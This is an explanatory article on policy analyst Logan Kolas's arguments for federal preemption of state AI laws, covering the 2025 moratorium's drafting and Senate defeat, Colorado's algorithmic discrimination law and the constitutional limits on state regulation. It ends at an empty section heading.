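# Logan Kolas on federal preemption of state AI laws and the 2025 moratorium

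## Who Logan Kolas is and what he argued before the moratorium

Logan Kolas is an American policy analyst who argues that Congress should override many state laws on artificial intelligence (AI), which is known as federal preemption. Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI statute, while state legislatures have written their own rules. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI rules for ten years through a budget bill clause that became known as the moratorium. The Senate struck the clause on July 1, 2025, a decision that Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads as a clear rejection of the attempt. Kolas still argues for preemption. He is on the free-market right, where many people would rather keep power in the states, and his writing from before 2025 explains much of how he came to support preemption.

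Kolas grew up in Cincinnati, studied economics and political science at George Washington University, and earned a master's degree in applied economics at the University of Maryland. He worked as a research associate at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, where he studied trade policy and the burden of regulation on American firms. He then became an economic policy analyst at the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, Ohio, where he wrote about state taxes, labor markets and technology. He is now Director of Technology Policy at the American Consumer Institute in Arlington, Virginia. *New Hampshire Digital Choice Act* (Kolas, 2026), his written testimony to a New Hampshire legislative committee, describes the institute as independent and "dedicated to promoting consumer welfare" by improving public understanding of how regulation affects consumers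 in a free market. By contrast, SourceWatch's *American Consumer Institute*, an entry in a wiki about lobbying, repeats a charge by the journalist Lee Fang that a telecom consultant organized the institute to serve its funders. That charge is about the institute and does not bear on whether Kolas's arguments are sound.

### What federal preemption means

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, under which a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute which state laws it displaces. It can also preempt by implication, when a statute has no such clause but a court infers from its scope or purpose that Congress left no room for the state law.

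A short guide from Duke University (2022) describes the forms of implied preemption. In field preemption, the federal rules are so complete, or the federal interest so dominant, that the states may add nothing. In impossibility preemption, nobody could obey both laws, as when a state orders a company to publish a document that federal law orders it to keep secret. In obstacle preemption, a company could obey both laws, but the state law would defeat what Congress set out to do. Sykes and Vanatko (2019), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, give the example of a federal "ceiling", where Congress wanted its standard to be the strictest a firm would face and a state demands more. Congress can also write a savings clause, which preserves certain categories of state law.

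What Congress puts in place of the state rules it removes matters more for the argument over AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) defines preemption as the idea that Congress should override state laws "with national-level standards", and several recent bills fit that description. ITIF's *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (2026) describes the SECURE Data Act, a House Republican bill that would replace state privacy laws with one national standard. The draft Great American AI Act would do something similar for AI by creating a nationwide regulatory framework (WLF, 2026).

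But Congress can also forbid the states to regulate and enact nothing itself. In *Null Preemption*, the legal scholar Nash (2010) named this practice and found that it had historically been uncommon. The 2025 moratorium came close to it. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general, in a letter that the Colorado Attorney General (2025) co-led, complained that the moratorium would remove state protections "without replacing them with a viable federal regulatory framework". Nash is mostly worried about federal agencies that block state rules while declining to write their own, and he thinks the practice is rarely justified. He allows an exception when the federal government wants to stop states from imposing costs on one another and a national rule would cost more than it is worth. Kolas's case for limiting state AI laws fits that exception fairly well.

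### Privacy law as the first test

Kolas developed his view of preemption on data privacy before he applied it to AI. By August 2023, twelve states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, and Congress had passed none. In the Buckeye Institute's *A Federalism Opportunity in A Congressional Failure* (2023), Kolas wrote that a federal law overriding this patchwork (critics' word for differing state laws that apply to the same product) would be "optimal", provided it was clear and concise and limited the power of the agencies that would enforce it.

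He did not expect Congress to manage this, so most of the brief is about what states could do on their own. His main proposal was the interstate compact, an agreement under which several states enforce an identical law, as they already do for professional licenses. States that liked a lighter approach might join Ohio and Tennessee, and others might join California. A company would then face a few sets of rules instead of dozens, and Congress could see which provisions the states preferred. Kolas argued that states outside any compact should at least copy an existing law closely. He gave Montana as an example of what to avoid. It borrowed from other states' laws but lowered a common threshold for coverage from 100,000 consumers to 50,000, which created another compliance regime.

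He was blunter later that year in an op-ed in The Hill, *On data privacy, look to the states and not to Europe*. He wrote that Congress would ideally preempt the states, but that two decades of inaction showed it "cannot be trusted" to pass responsible rules.

Kolas did support some regulation. In *Key Principles for State Data Privacy Laws*, Kolas (2023) criticized the European Union's privacy regime at length, but he also faulted the American approach for having "vested data rights in businesses too heavily" and losing the public's trust. He wanted states to let consumers opt out of the collection of sensitive data and to have attorneys general enforce the rules. He also wanted to give a legal defense to firms that followed the best practices of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency.

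### The 2024 paper on healthcare AI

Kolas brought the same views to AI in *A Healthcare World Reimagined* (Hederman and Kolas, 2024), a paper published on April 1, 2024, which he wrote with Rea Hederman, the executive director of Buckeye's Economic Research Center. The paper starts from a shortage of doctors and nurses, whose supply has not kept up with the demands of an aging population. The median American was 30 years old in 1980 and 38.9 in 2022. Medical errors and missed diagnoses cost up to $20 billion a year and contribute to roughly 100,000 early deaths. AI systems already warn doctors of sepsis sooner than human diagnosticians do, and catch mistaken prescriptions. If that is right, rules that delay such tools lead to avoidable deaths, and the rest of the paper's argument depends on this point.

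Hederman and Kolas first criticize the federal government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training plans, on who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and on the results of safety tests. The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report them, and it set up a health department task force that could propose regulation. Hederman and Kolas predicted that this red tape would "strangle" AI development. They argue that the fixed costs of a reporting rule are harder on start-ups, which have to take time away from building their product, than on large companies, which have lawyers and lobbyists at hand. They cite an estimate that regulation lowers economic growth by two percent a year, but that estimate covers regulation in general and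 is weak evidence of what this order would have cost.

Hederman and Kolas also criticized individual agencies. The Food and Drug Administration was encouraging universities and large technology companies to form "assurance laboratories" to vet medical AI, and smaller firms feared that their biggest competitors would help write the rules. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, had said that health and location data should be off limits for training AI. Hederman and Kolas replied that models trained on less data would represent patients less well and be more biased as a result.

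Hederman and Kolas criticized the states just as harshly. By their count, lawmakers in half the states, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C., introduced over 150 AI bills in 2023, and state legislatures were considering more than 400 in early 2024. Most bills never become law, and they counted ten states with AI language in laws that passed or took effect in 2023. Some of the proposals were sweeping. A Hawaii bill would have made developers wait for government permission, and a California bill would have required them either to take precautions before training a model or to certify its safety themselves at the risk of perjury charges. Hederman and Kolas also warned against laws on algorithmic bias. They argued that a developer required to show equal accuracy across groups can comply by making a diagnostic tool worse for the patients it serves best, which researchers at Oxford call "levelling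 down".

The argument is most concrete about small firms. Google spent $31 billion on AI research and development in 2022, while the average AI start-up runs on about $655,000 a year. One request from a consumer to see or delete personal data can cost a company $1,400 to handle. At that rate, a hundred requests would cost $140,000, more than a fifth of the start-up's budget. The hundred is an illustration, and the authors do not show how many requests a firm of that size receives. They also concede that most states, including California, have tried to exempt small firms, but reply that California's small businesses were still likely to bear a disproportionate burden and that Washington State's health-data law has no such exemption.

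The paper's largest number comes from a 2022 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors a single national standard. The foundation estimated, before ChatGPT appeared, that if every state passed its own privacy law, the costs falling outside each law's home state could reach $98 billion to $112 billion a year. The states had not passed all fifty laws then and still have not. Hederman and Kolas justify using the estimate by arguing that privacy law is already AI law, because it governs the data from which AI systems learn. That is partly true, but the estimate still does not measure what state AI laws cost.

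A bill in New York proposed a robot tax, which is a tax on employers who replace workers with machines or software. Hederman and Kolas object that it could fall on software that helps workers without replacing anyone. They say doctors badly need such help because medical information, which doubled about every seven years in the 1980s, now doubles every 73 days, faster than any doctor can read. They don't estimate how much such a tax would slow the use of AI in hospitals.

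They instead proposed changes for both levels of government. Regulators should have to prove that a technology does harm before they restrict it. Congress should write the law itself and stop delegating the job to agencies. Governments should rely on "soft law", meaning voluntary standards such as NIST's, and set up regulatory sandboxes, where developers test products under official supervision with some rules suspended. They still proposed the compact to address differences between states, but it now covered AI statutes as well as privacy.

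Kolas and Hederman discuss preemption only briefly in the paper, and only for privacy. They wrote that a single federal privacy law that displaced state laws "may be preferable", on the same condition that Kolas had set in 2023. They did not ask Congress to preempt state AI laws. In April 2024, that would have given control over AI regulation to a federal government whose approach they had just attacked for several pages. They also wrote that a patchwork of state laws "may prove no less damaging than federal agencies". President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed one of Kolas's reasons to fear federal control of AI. His later support for federal power is therefore best understood as support for whichever level of government would regulate less.

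### "Big-government federalism"

In a blog post, Kolas called the state half of this complaint "big-government federalism". An undated notice of the post, *“Big-Government Federalism” and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that he criticized the many recent state laws on AI and listed the advantages that AI companies enjoy in the United States. "Big-government federalism", he wrote, "erodes these advantages at every turn". He may have written the post before or after May 2025, when the moratorium reached public debate, but its idea continues what he wrote at Buckeye.

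Free-market writers usually like federalism because it makes governments compete. A state that taxes or regulates too much loses people and businesses to its neighbors. This restrains a state only if people and businesses can escape its rules by leaving. A factory can do that, but a software company often cannot, because privacy and AI laws tend to apply based on where the customer is. A developer in Texas with users in California must obey California's law or give up the California market.

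Kolas gave the rest of his reasoning in his Buckeye texts. In the 2023 brief he cited an estimate that California's privacy law would cost Californians $46 billion and people in other states, who have no vote in California, another $32 billion. In 2024 he and Hederman predicted that Washington's health-data law would become the default national standard, since nearly every company that handles health data would have to comply with it. On this view, one state can regulate the whole country, and fifty states can do so at once in different ways, so the total amount of government grows even though no single state has done anything extraordinary.

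This has some support among libertarians. A Cato Institute policy analysis argues that federalism can protect or endanger liberty, depending on circumstances, and that the danger is greatest for owners of things that cannot be moved, especially land. A software company can easily move its software but not its customers, so Kolas's argument works to the extent that customers tie a company to a state as land ties its owner. R Street, a free-market think tank on his side of the debate, adds the constitutional point that federalism divides responsibilities between two levels of government and is not the same as states' rights.

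Other conservatives were unpersuaded. Cochrane (2025), in *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, wrote for the Heritage Foundation that the moratorium would keep states from enforcing "commonsense safeguards" just as AI was beginning to upend society. Another conservative writer, in the Washington Examiner's *Federalism doesn’t end with artificial intelligence*, asked whether conservatives who wanted to sideline the states on AI were being consistent with their principles. Kolas has a fair answer on consistency, since he had called federal preemption of privacy law "optimal" in 2023, under a Democratic president. Cochrane's objection is harder for him to answer, because the idea of big-government federalism includes the costs a state law imposes on other states but leaves out the protections it gives their residents, such as when a Washington State law makes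 the health data of someone in Ohio safer.

The moratorium also fit Kolas's condition poorly. He had asked for a clear, narrow federal statute that gave agencies little room to expand it. The May 2025 proposal gave agencies no new powers over AI companies, but it set no federal rules for those companies.

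## The ten-year moratorium and its removal by the Senate

### Section 43201(c) of the House bill

House Republicans placed the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax and spending bill. The bill moved through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. A separate AI bill would have needed Democratic votes to reach 60.

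The moratorium first appeared in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Title IV—Energy and Commerce, Subtitle C—Communications* (2025), a draft dated May 11. For ten years, it would have barred states, counties and cities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still pass AI laws, but they could not enforce new or existing ones. The draft defined an automated decision system as any process built on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. This would include a bank's credit-scoring formula, even if the bank did not consider it AI.

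The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. Republicans had changed the clause in two ways before the vote, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They added an exception for laws with criminal penalties, and they limited the ban to AI that had "entered into interstate commerce". The commerce phrase referred to Congress's constitutional power over interstate trade, but it narrowed the ban very little because it described the AI product, not the state law. California could not have saved a law by applying it only to Californians if companies sold the product nationwide. A tool that a state university built for its own use might have stayed outside the ban.

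The text that the House passed, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces, let states keep enforcing some laws:

- laws whose primary purpose and effect is to make AI easier to deploy, for example by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, data handling, documentation, liability or taxes, for instance), unless federal law imposes the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it equally on other systems that do a comparable job
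- laws that charge no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems without AI
- any provision, to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty

A generally applicable law, such as one against fraud, covers AI and everything else alike. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two supporters of the moratorium, treats each exception as enough by itself to save a law. But the clause joins the first three items with "and", and puts "or" only before the criminal one. Under a literal reading, a neutral consumer law would also need to have promoting AI as its main purpose, which almost no consumer law does. A court might well have rejected that reading, because it would have made the exception for generally applicable laws nearly useless.

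The loose drafting led to a public dispute over which laws the moratorium would block. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that it could stop states from enforcing "even basic consumer protection and anti-fraud laws" where AI was involved. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, replied that such laws "still apply to AI companies", as quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). Rinehart was probably right about fraud, because an ordinary fraud statute does not regulate AI and so would not have needed an exception.

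### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The Senate's Byrd Rule bars a provision from a reconciliation bill if the provision doesn't affect the budget or affects it only incidentally to some other aim. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the House clause failed this test because its main effect was to limit the states. According to Frazier and Thierer, supporters replied that the clause belonged to a $500 million program to modernize federal computer systems, and that a single national market for AI would raise tax revenue. Both replies were weak, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

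Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around the problem by tying the moratorium to federal funding. His committee released its text on June 5. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, states had to hold off on regulating AI for ten years to receive a share of $500 million in new funds for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays for high-speed internet where it is lacking. Axios (2025) reported that by June 23 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had approved a version that used the term "temporary pause" instead of "moratorium."

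The new version was legally much weaker because a state could turn down the money and keep its AI rules. AEI's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025) called it "not a moratorium at all". It was also a poor remedy for a patchwork of state laws. The states with the most AI laws had the most reason to refuse, and California, where The Markup counted 20 such laws and 30 more proposals, could have kept regulating companies based elsewhere. The condition would have put the most pressure on states that badly needed broadband. Venzke (2025), writing to senators for the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that it forced states to choose between regulating AI and connecting homes without service.

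Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed this text because she thought it would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise. It cut the period from ten years to five and, according to Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group that opposed it, exempted laws protecting children, artists and workers and laws against identity theft. The Consumer Federation of America objected in *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) that a test added by the deal would block any state law that "disproportionately burdens" AI systems.

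Under this test, a company could have challenged almost any of the nominally exempt laws in court, because a law written specifically about AI nearly always burdens AI more than anything else. Public Citizen thought the test made the exemptions "meaningless", but that is too strong, since a court could have found that many child safety laws burden AI no more than other products.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act under each version

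Opponents of the moratorium often cited Tennessee's ELVIS Act as an example. *A Trojan Horse in Congress*, a campaign page against the moratorium by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, lists it among the laws that Blackburn, Senator Maria Cantwell and 40 state attorneys general feared losing. The Act, passed in 2024, contains two rules that the moratorium would have affected differently. One lets performers and others sue when someone uses their voice without permission. The other makes people liable for distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce unauthorized imitations of a voice.

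Under the committee draft of May 11, the rule on using a voice would probably have survived because it treats a human impersonator and a voice-cloning program alike, as the exception for generally applicable laws required. The rule on tools was more likely to be preempted. Its wording covers any technology, but the tools that clone voices today run on AI, and Tennessee would have had to point to comparable tools without AI that faced the same liability. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), written in December about a later proposal, LawAI found no case that shed much light on what "generally applicable" means for AI preemption, and expected the answer to take years.

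The House's changes would have helped Tennessee only a little. The exception for criminal penalties preserved a provision "to the extent" that breaking it is a crime. A court could have read that to allow prosecutions but still bar the private lawsuits a singer would bring. The commerce phrase did not help, since companies offer voice-cloning software nationwide.

Under Cruz's June version, Tennessee could have kept the entire Act by declining the broadband money. If it took the money, the rule on tools would again have been in doubt. The Cruz–Blackburn text protected the Act best on paper, because it exempted laws protecting artists. But a developer could still have argued that liability for voice-cloning tools falls almost wholly on AI companies and so burdens them disproportionately. Blackburn and the attorneys general therefore had good reason to worry about the rule on tools, but much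 less to worry about the rule on voices.

### The states' rights objection

The opposition reached well beyond Democrats. Seventeen Republican governors, including those of Arkansas, Georgia, Tennessee and Utah, told the Senate they could not support a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". They asked Congress to let states serve as "laboratories of democracy", trying policies that other states can learn from. Legislators from all 50 states also objected. The Markup lists the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals among the opposing groups. Republican dissenters in Congress worried about states' rights, deepfakes (realistic AI imitations of real people) and job losses.

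The governors argued that Congress should not use its preemption power to stop states from responding to harm, though they did not deny that it had the power. Their complaint was stronger because the moratorium put no federal rules in place of the states' own. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center gave a conservative reply in the Washington Examiner's *An important new AI battle is just beginning* (2025). He wrote that federalism does not give states "carte blanche to regulate on any given topic", and that California and New York should not be able to export their rules to everyone else. Exporting rules in this way is close to what Kolas calls big-government federalism. Czerniawski's argument answers the governors where a state's law affects people in other states, but not where the harm and the law are both local, as when a state restricts how its own police use face recognition.

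Frazier and Thierer offer a more practical defense. They argue that states would keep their power so long as they wrote laws that do not single out AI. They suggest that a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its discrimination law "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But the moratorium covered automated decision systems by name and defined them broadly enough to include most statistical scoring, so the law they recommend might well have been unenforceable. A state would have been safer with a law against discrimination by any lender, human or machine, and many states already have one. The defense works for broad prohibitions of that kind, but not for duties that make sense only for software, such as testing a hiring program for bias before an employer uses it.

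Phil Weiser, the Colorado attorney general who had co-led the attorneys general's letter, accepted part of the supporters' complaint, conceding in a separate letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, that some state laws may hinder innovation. His answer to bad state laws was "to improve them, not to block all states". His own state is a fair test of that answer. Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024. Governor Jared Polis, who later supported the moratorium, signed the law while warning of a "complex compliance regime". Kolas recounts in *AI Policy Contagion*, a March 2026 R Street Institute article he co-wrote, that Colorado's lawmakers then spent two years trying to scale the law back and delaying it. He calls this "buyer's remorse" and notes that several other states took up the same model anyway. Weiser could cite the same two years as proof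 that states correct their mistakes.

Opponents also called the moratorium a gift to large technology companies. Czerniawski replied that those companies gain most from a patchwork of state laws, because they can afford the lawyers and start-ups cannot. Kolas had made a similar point about compliance costs in 2024. But even if a patchwork protects large companies from new competitors, they may still prefer to have no rules, so the reply does not refute the charge.

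### The collapse of the deal and the 99–1 vote

The compromise lasted about a day. Blackburn withdrew from the deal during the Senate's "vote-a-rama", a 27-hour run of votes on amendments. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, she joined Cantwell, Ed Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins on an amendment to strike the moratorium. The amendment passed 99–1 early on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51–50, and President Trump signed it on July 4. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (2025), Blackburn's office presented the result as a victory for children, creators and conservatives.

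The tally overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz had led the work on the Senate version and negotiated for it until the last night, yet he too voted to strike it. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, his side had almost certainly lost. Republicans held 53 seats and the Democrats were united, so four Republican votes were enough to remove the clause, and Blackburn and Collins already made two. Senators who favored the moratorium could no longer save it, and voting to keep it would have invited attacks over child safety. The roll call doesn't show how many of the 99 reasoned this way. The House vote is no better as a measure of support, since members were voting on a whole tax and spending bill.

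Some people who sympathized with the moratorium still thought the vote accurately measured the opposition. Writing for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Loesel (2025) predicted in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI* that a separate bill would be "dead on arrival". This prediction is sound even if the tally was inflated, because a moratorium outside reconciliation would need 60 votes, and Cruz could not hold 50 for a version he had already cut to five years and filled with exemptions. The effort continued after the vote. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working toward preemption, and Hung sees in the episode a lasting pressure to centralize authority over new technology.

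### Kolas's record on the moratorium

Kolas is not known to have argued for the moratorium or commented on its removal in any article, testimony or letter from May to August 2025. He may have done so, but the arguments for the moratorium above are from the people named, not Kolas.

Kolas's documented support for preempting state AI laws begins in January 2026, six months after the vote, with a coalition letter from Americans for Prosperity (2026), a conservative advocacy group. He signed it for the American Consumer Institute, alongside Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. The signatories ask for a "temporary federal preemption framework" while Congress works toward a lasting national approach. Some supporters had defended the moratorium in a similar way. On the day of the Senate vote, ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against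 Costly State AI Laws* (2025) said that a pause would have given Congress "the space to craft a single, consistent framework".

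## The argument that state AI laws burden interstate commerce

Kolas's 2026 case against state AI laws is mainly about trade between states. It builds on his earlier arguments that one large state can set rules for the whole country and that compliance costs burden small firms most, and adds that bad laws spread from state to state. The R Street Institute article on "policy contagion" that he co-wrote in March 2026 concludes that some federal oversight "will eventually be essential" because state and local rules threaten to undermine interstate technology markets.

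### The AI Terrible Ten

Most of the article's examples come from the American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten*, which ranks the state AI policies the institute considers worst. The article calls it "our" report, credits it to the institute and R Street together, and describes it as new in March 2026. The report sorts state proposals from 2025 into ten categories and names one or two of the worst in each.

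| Rank | Kind of policy | Example | Signed into law by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules against algorithmic bias | Colorado's Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 24-205) | Yes |
| 2 | Precautionary regulation | Hawaii's AI Safety and Regulation Act | No |
| 3 | Limits on pricing by algorithm | New York's disclosure act and California's antitrust amendments | Yes |
| 4 | Automation taxes | New York's Robot Tax Act | No |
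| 5 | Omnibus packages | Florida's AI Bill of Rights | No |
| 6 | Bans on AI mental healthcare | Nevada's AB 406 | Yes |
| 7 | Safety rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) | New York's RAISE Act | Yes |
| 8 | Labels for AI-made content | California's AI Transparency Act amendments | Yes |
| 9 | Ownership of models and their output | Arkansas's ownership act | Yes |
| 10 | Tougher treatment of crimes involving AI | Michigan's penal code amendments | No |

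The report's executive summary includes no scoring rule and no estimate of what any of the ten would cost. According to the article, Colorado ranks first because bills like its own keep spreading. The ranking is a judgment by advocates, and a reader who likes the laws could rank them differently without getting any fact wrong.

The list also mixes laws that reach across state lines with laws that barely do. New York's robot tax would fall mostly on employers in New York. Arkansas's act determines who owns AI-generated content, and Michigan's bill concerns criminals. These may be bad policies, but they do little to support the argument that state laws burden interstate commerce. Labeling rules and safety rules for frontier models support it much more, because developers tend to build one product for the whole country.

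The claim that bad ideas spread has better support. Florida's proposal inspired a similar one in Louisiana. In 2025, California's legislature amended the state's AI Transparency Act to make large platforms label AI-generated content. Governor Gavin Newsom soon asked for a fix, warning of "unintended consequences", but by then, according to the article, the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. State lawmakers also made more than 50 proposals on algorithmic pricing in 2025.

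But copying creates a patchwork, and the harm Kolas describes, only if states change the law as they copy it. If every state copied one law word for word, a company would face a single rule, which is roughly what Kolas wanted from interstate compacts in 2023. His best example of the harm is chatbot regulation, where he and his co-author complain that each state has its own definitions and compliance regime. In other areas, states have moved closer together. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, describe a "Sacramento effect", in which New York agreed to amend its RAISE Act to nearly match California's law on frontier models.

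### Colorado's SB 24-205

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in May 2024. The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in, consequential decisions about people, such as whether to hire, insure or lend to them. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes its requirements. Suppose a Texas company sells a Denver employer a program that screens job applications. The employer would have had to adopt a written risk policy, assess the program's impact before using it, tell applicants about it and explain its decisions afterwards. The Texas company would have had to give the employer documents on the known or foreseeable risks of discrimination and on how it managed its data.

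The Texas company could have written those documents for its Colorado customers alone. The act could have affected other states through a further duty to "use reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. If the company found that its program rejected older applicants far more often than younger ones, it might have had to retrain the program. If it sold only one version, employers in Ohio would then have received the retrained program too, even though Ohio has no say in Colorado's laws. This is the clearest example of Kolas's concern, though the change might have helped older applicants in Ohio.

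Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, shared much of the worry. R Street's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* quotes his signing statement. He wrote that most discrimination laws require intent, but this one regulated the results of AI systems "regardless of intent". He asked for a federal approach that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens". He still signed the act because he thought its guardrails and long lead time were adequate.

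Colorado's act, the policy at the top of the Terrible Ten, was to take effect on February 1, 2026. Lawmakers failed to agree on amendments in their 2025 session and again in a special session that August, then moved the date to June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general then agreed with xAI and the Justice Department to suspend the court's deadlines, and a magistrate judge barred enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. On May 14, before the act had taken effect, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

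The new law requires much less of the Texas company. It must tell the Denver employer what the program is for, what kinds of data trained it, what its limits are and when not to use it. The new law drops the duty of care and no longer requires the employer to have a risk policy or complete an impact assessment. Existing discrimination law applies instead. Rejected applicants can ask to correct wrong data and to have a person review the decision. But the new law covers more kinds of technology, because it applies to any that computes an output from personal data and materially influences the decision, whether or not anyone would call it AI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

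SB 26-189 is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and its details were still in dispute in autumn 2026. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) said in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies should get at least twelve months after the final rules appear. In July, the Federal Trade Commission suggested in a proposed statement that federal law on unfair and deceptive practices may preempt even the narrower version.

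The repeal gives both sides evidence. It shows that a state can scale back its own law, although Colorado did so with a federal lawsuit pending and an executive order against it. It also weakens the claim that one state's law spreads to others, because more states considered similar bills than enacted them. Texas enacted a version that requires proof of intent, which Polis had found lacking in Colorado's act, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. Still, companies bore the cost of preparing for two years for rules that kept changing, even though nobody ever enforced the act.

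The size of the cost is much less clear. In another text for the Chamber, Crenshaw cites a projection that SB 24-205 would leave Colorado with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030, and describes using a similar method to estimate the effect of such rules nationwide. The projection comes from a Common Sense Institute report (2025), which says it mostly does not analyze the impact on consumers. It therefore leaves out most of what the act was for, such as the value to a qualified applicant of getting a job that a biased program would have denied. Crenshaw also complains that the Colorado attorney general's office published no figures on what the new rules would cost businesses.

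### What Congress may do and what courts would do alone

Congress almost certainly has the power to preempt laws like Colorado's. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce among the states, and since the 1930s the Supreme Court has usually read that power to include local activity that substantially affects interstate trade. An AI service sold online across the country falls well within it. But under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), Congress cannot order state legislatures to pass or not to pass laws, so a preemption statute has to regulate private parties, for instance by giving companies a right to operate free of certain state rules. The Court reads the 1978 law that stops states from regulating airline fares as giving airlines such a right, and Congress could write an AI statute on the same model.

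Kolas's side would have a much harder time persuading courts to strike down state AI laws while Congress does nothing. That argument depends on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that judges inferred from Congress's commerce power and that limits state laws burdening interstate commerce. Courts almost always strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Colorado's act treated in-state and out-of-state developers alike, so a challenger would need another ground. One is the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a neutral law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Challengers have also cited older cases to argue that a state may not control business outside its borders at all.

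xAI used both grounds. As Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains, the company argued that SB 24-205 covered any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, and that having to retrain models nationwide far outweighed "speculative" local benefits. The Justice Department argued only that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause by pushing companies to discriminate. Its silence on commerce means little, since the statute it used to enter the case is for equal protection claims. Colorado repealed the act before the court decided any of this.

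*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) suggests that xAI would have struggled. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states. The producers argued that cuts from a single pig end up in many states, so farmers across the country would have to rebuild their barns to comply. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere, and they read the older cases as aimed at states that had favored their own businesses. The Court split five to four against the producers on the balancing test. Some in the majority thought judges cannot weigh business costs against moral aims, and others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden on interstate trade. The other four justices would have let the claim go forward.

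Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, argues that AI differs from pork. A farmer can build new pens for the California market, but he writes that training a second frontier model for one state is "a billion dollar undertaking". A developer would instead change its only model, and everyone would get California's version. The pork producers said much the same about their pigs, so the argument is less novel than it sounds. It may still do better under the balancing test, which six justices in *Ross* wanted to keep, because a separate AI model costs much more. But it works only against laws that force a developer to change a model, not against duties to describe the training data or notify a job applicant.

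Frazier would leave such duties to the states. He wants Congress to govern how companies develop frontier models and the states to govern how people use them, including through disclosure rules "in specific contexts". Much of Colorado's new law fits that description. In House testimony, he also acknowledges that some scholars doubt that the Constitution contains a general ban on states regulating beyond their borders.

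The commerce argument is therefore much stronger as a reason for Congress to legislate than as a reason for a judge to strike a law down. Kolas and his ally Adam Thierer of R Street both use it to argue for legislation. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer urged Congress to assert its lead role over interstate commerce and avoid a "regulatory cacophony". He added that AI systems get better as more people use them, so rules that split the national market also make the product worse. That is plausible for a system that learns from its users' data, but less so for one that a company trains once and sells everywhere.

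### How many state laws regulate AI companies

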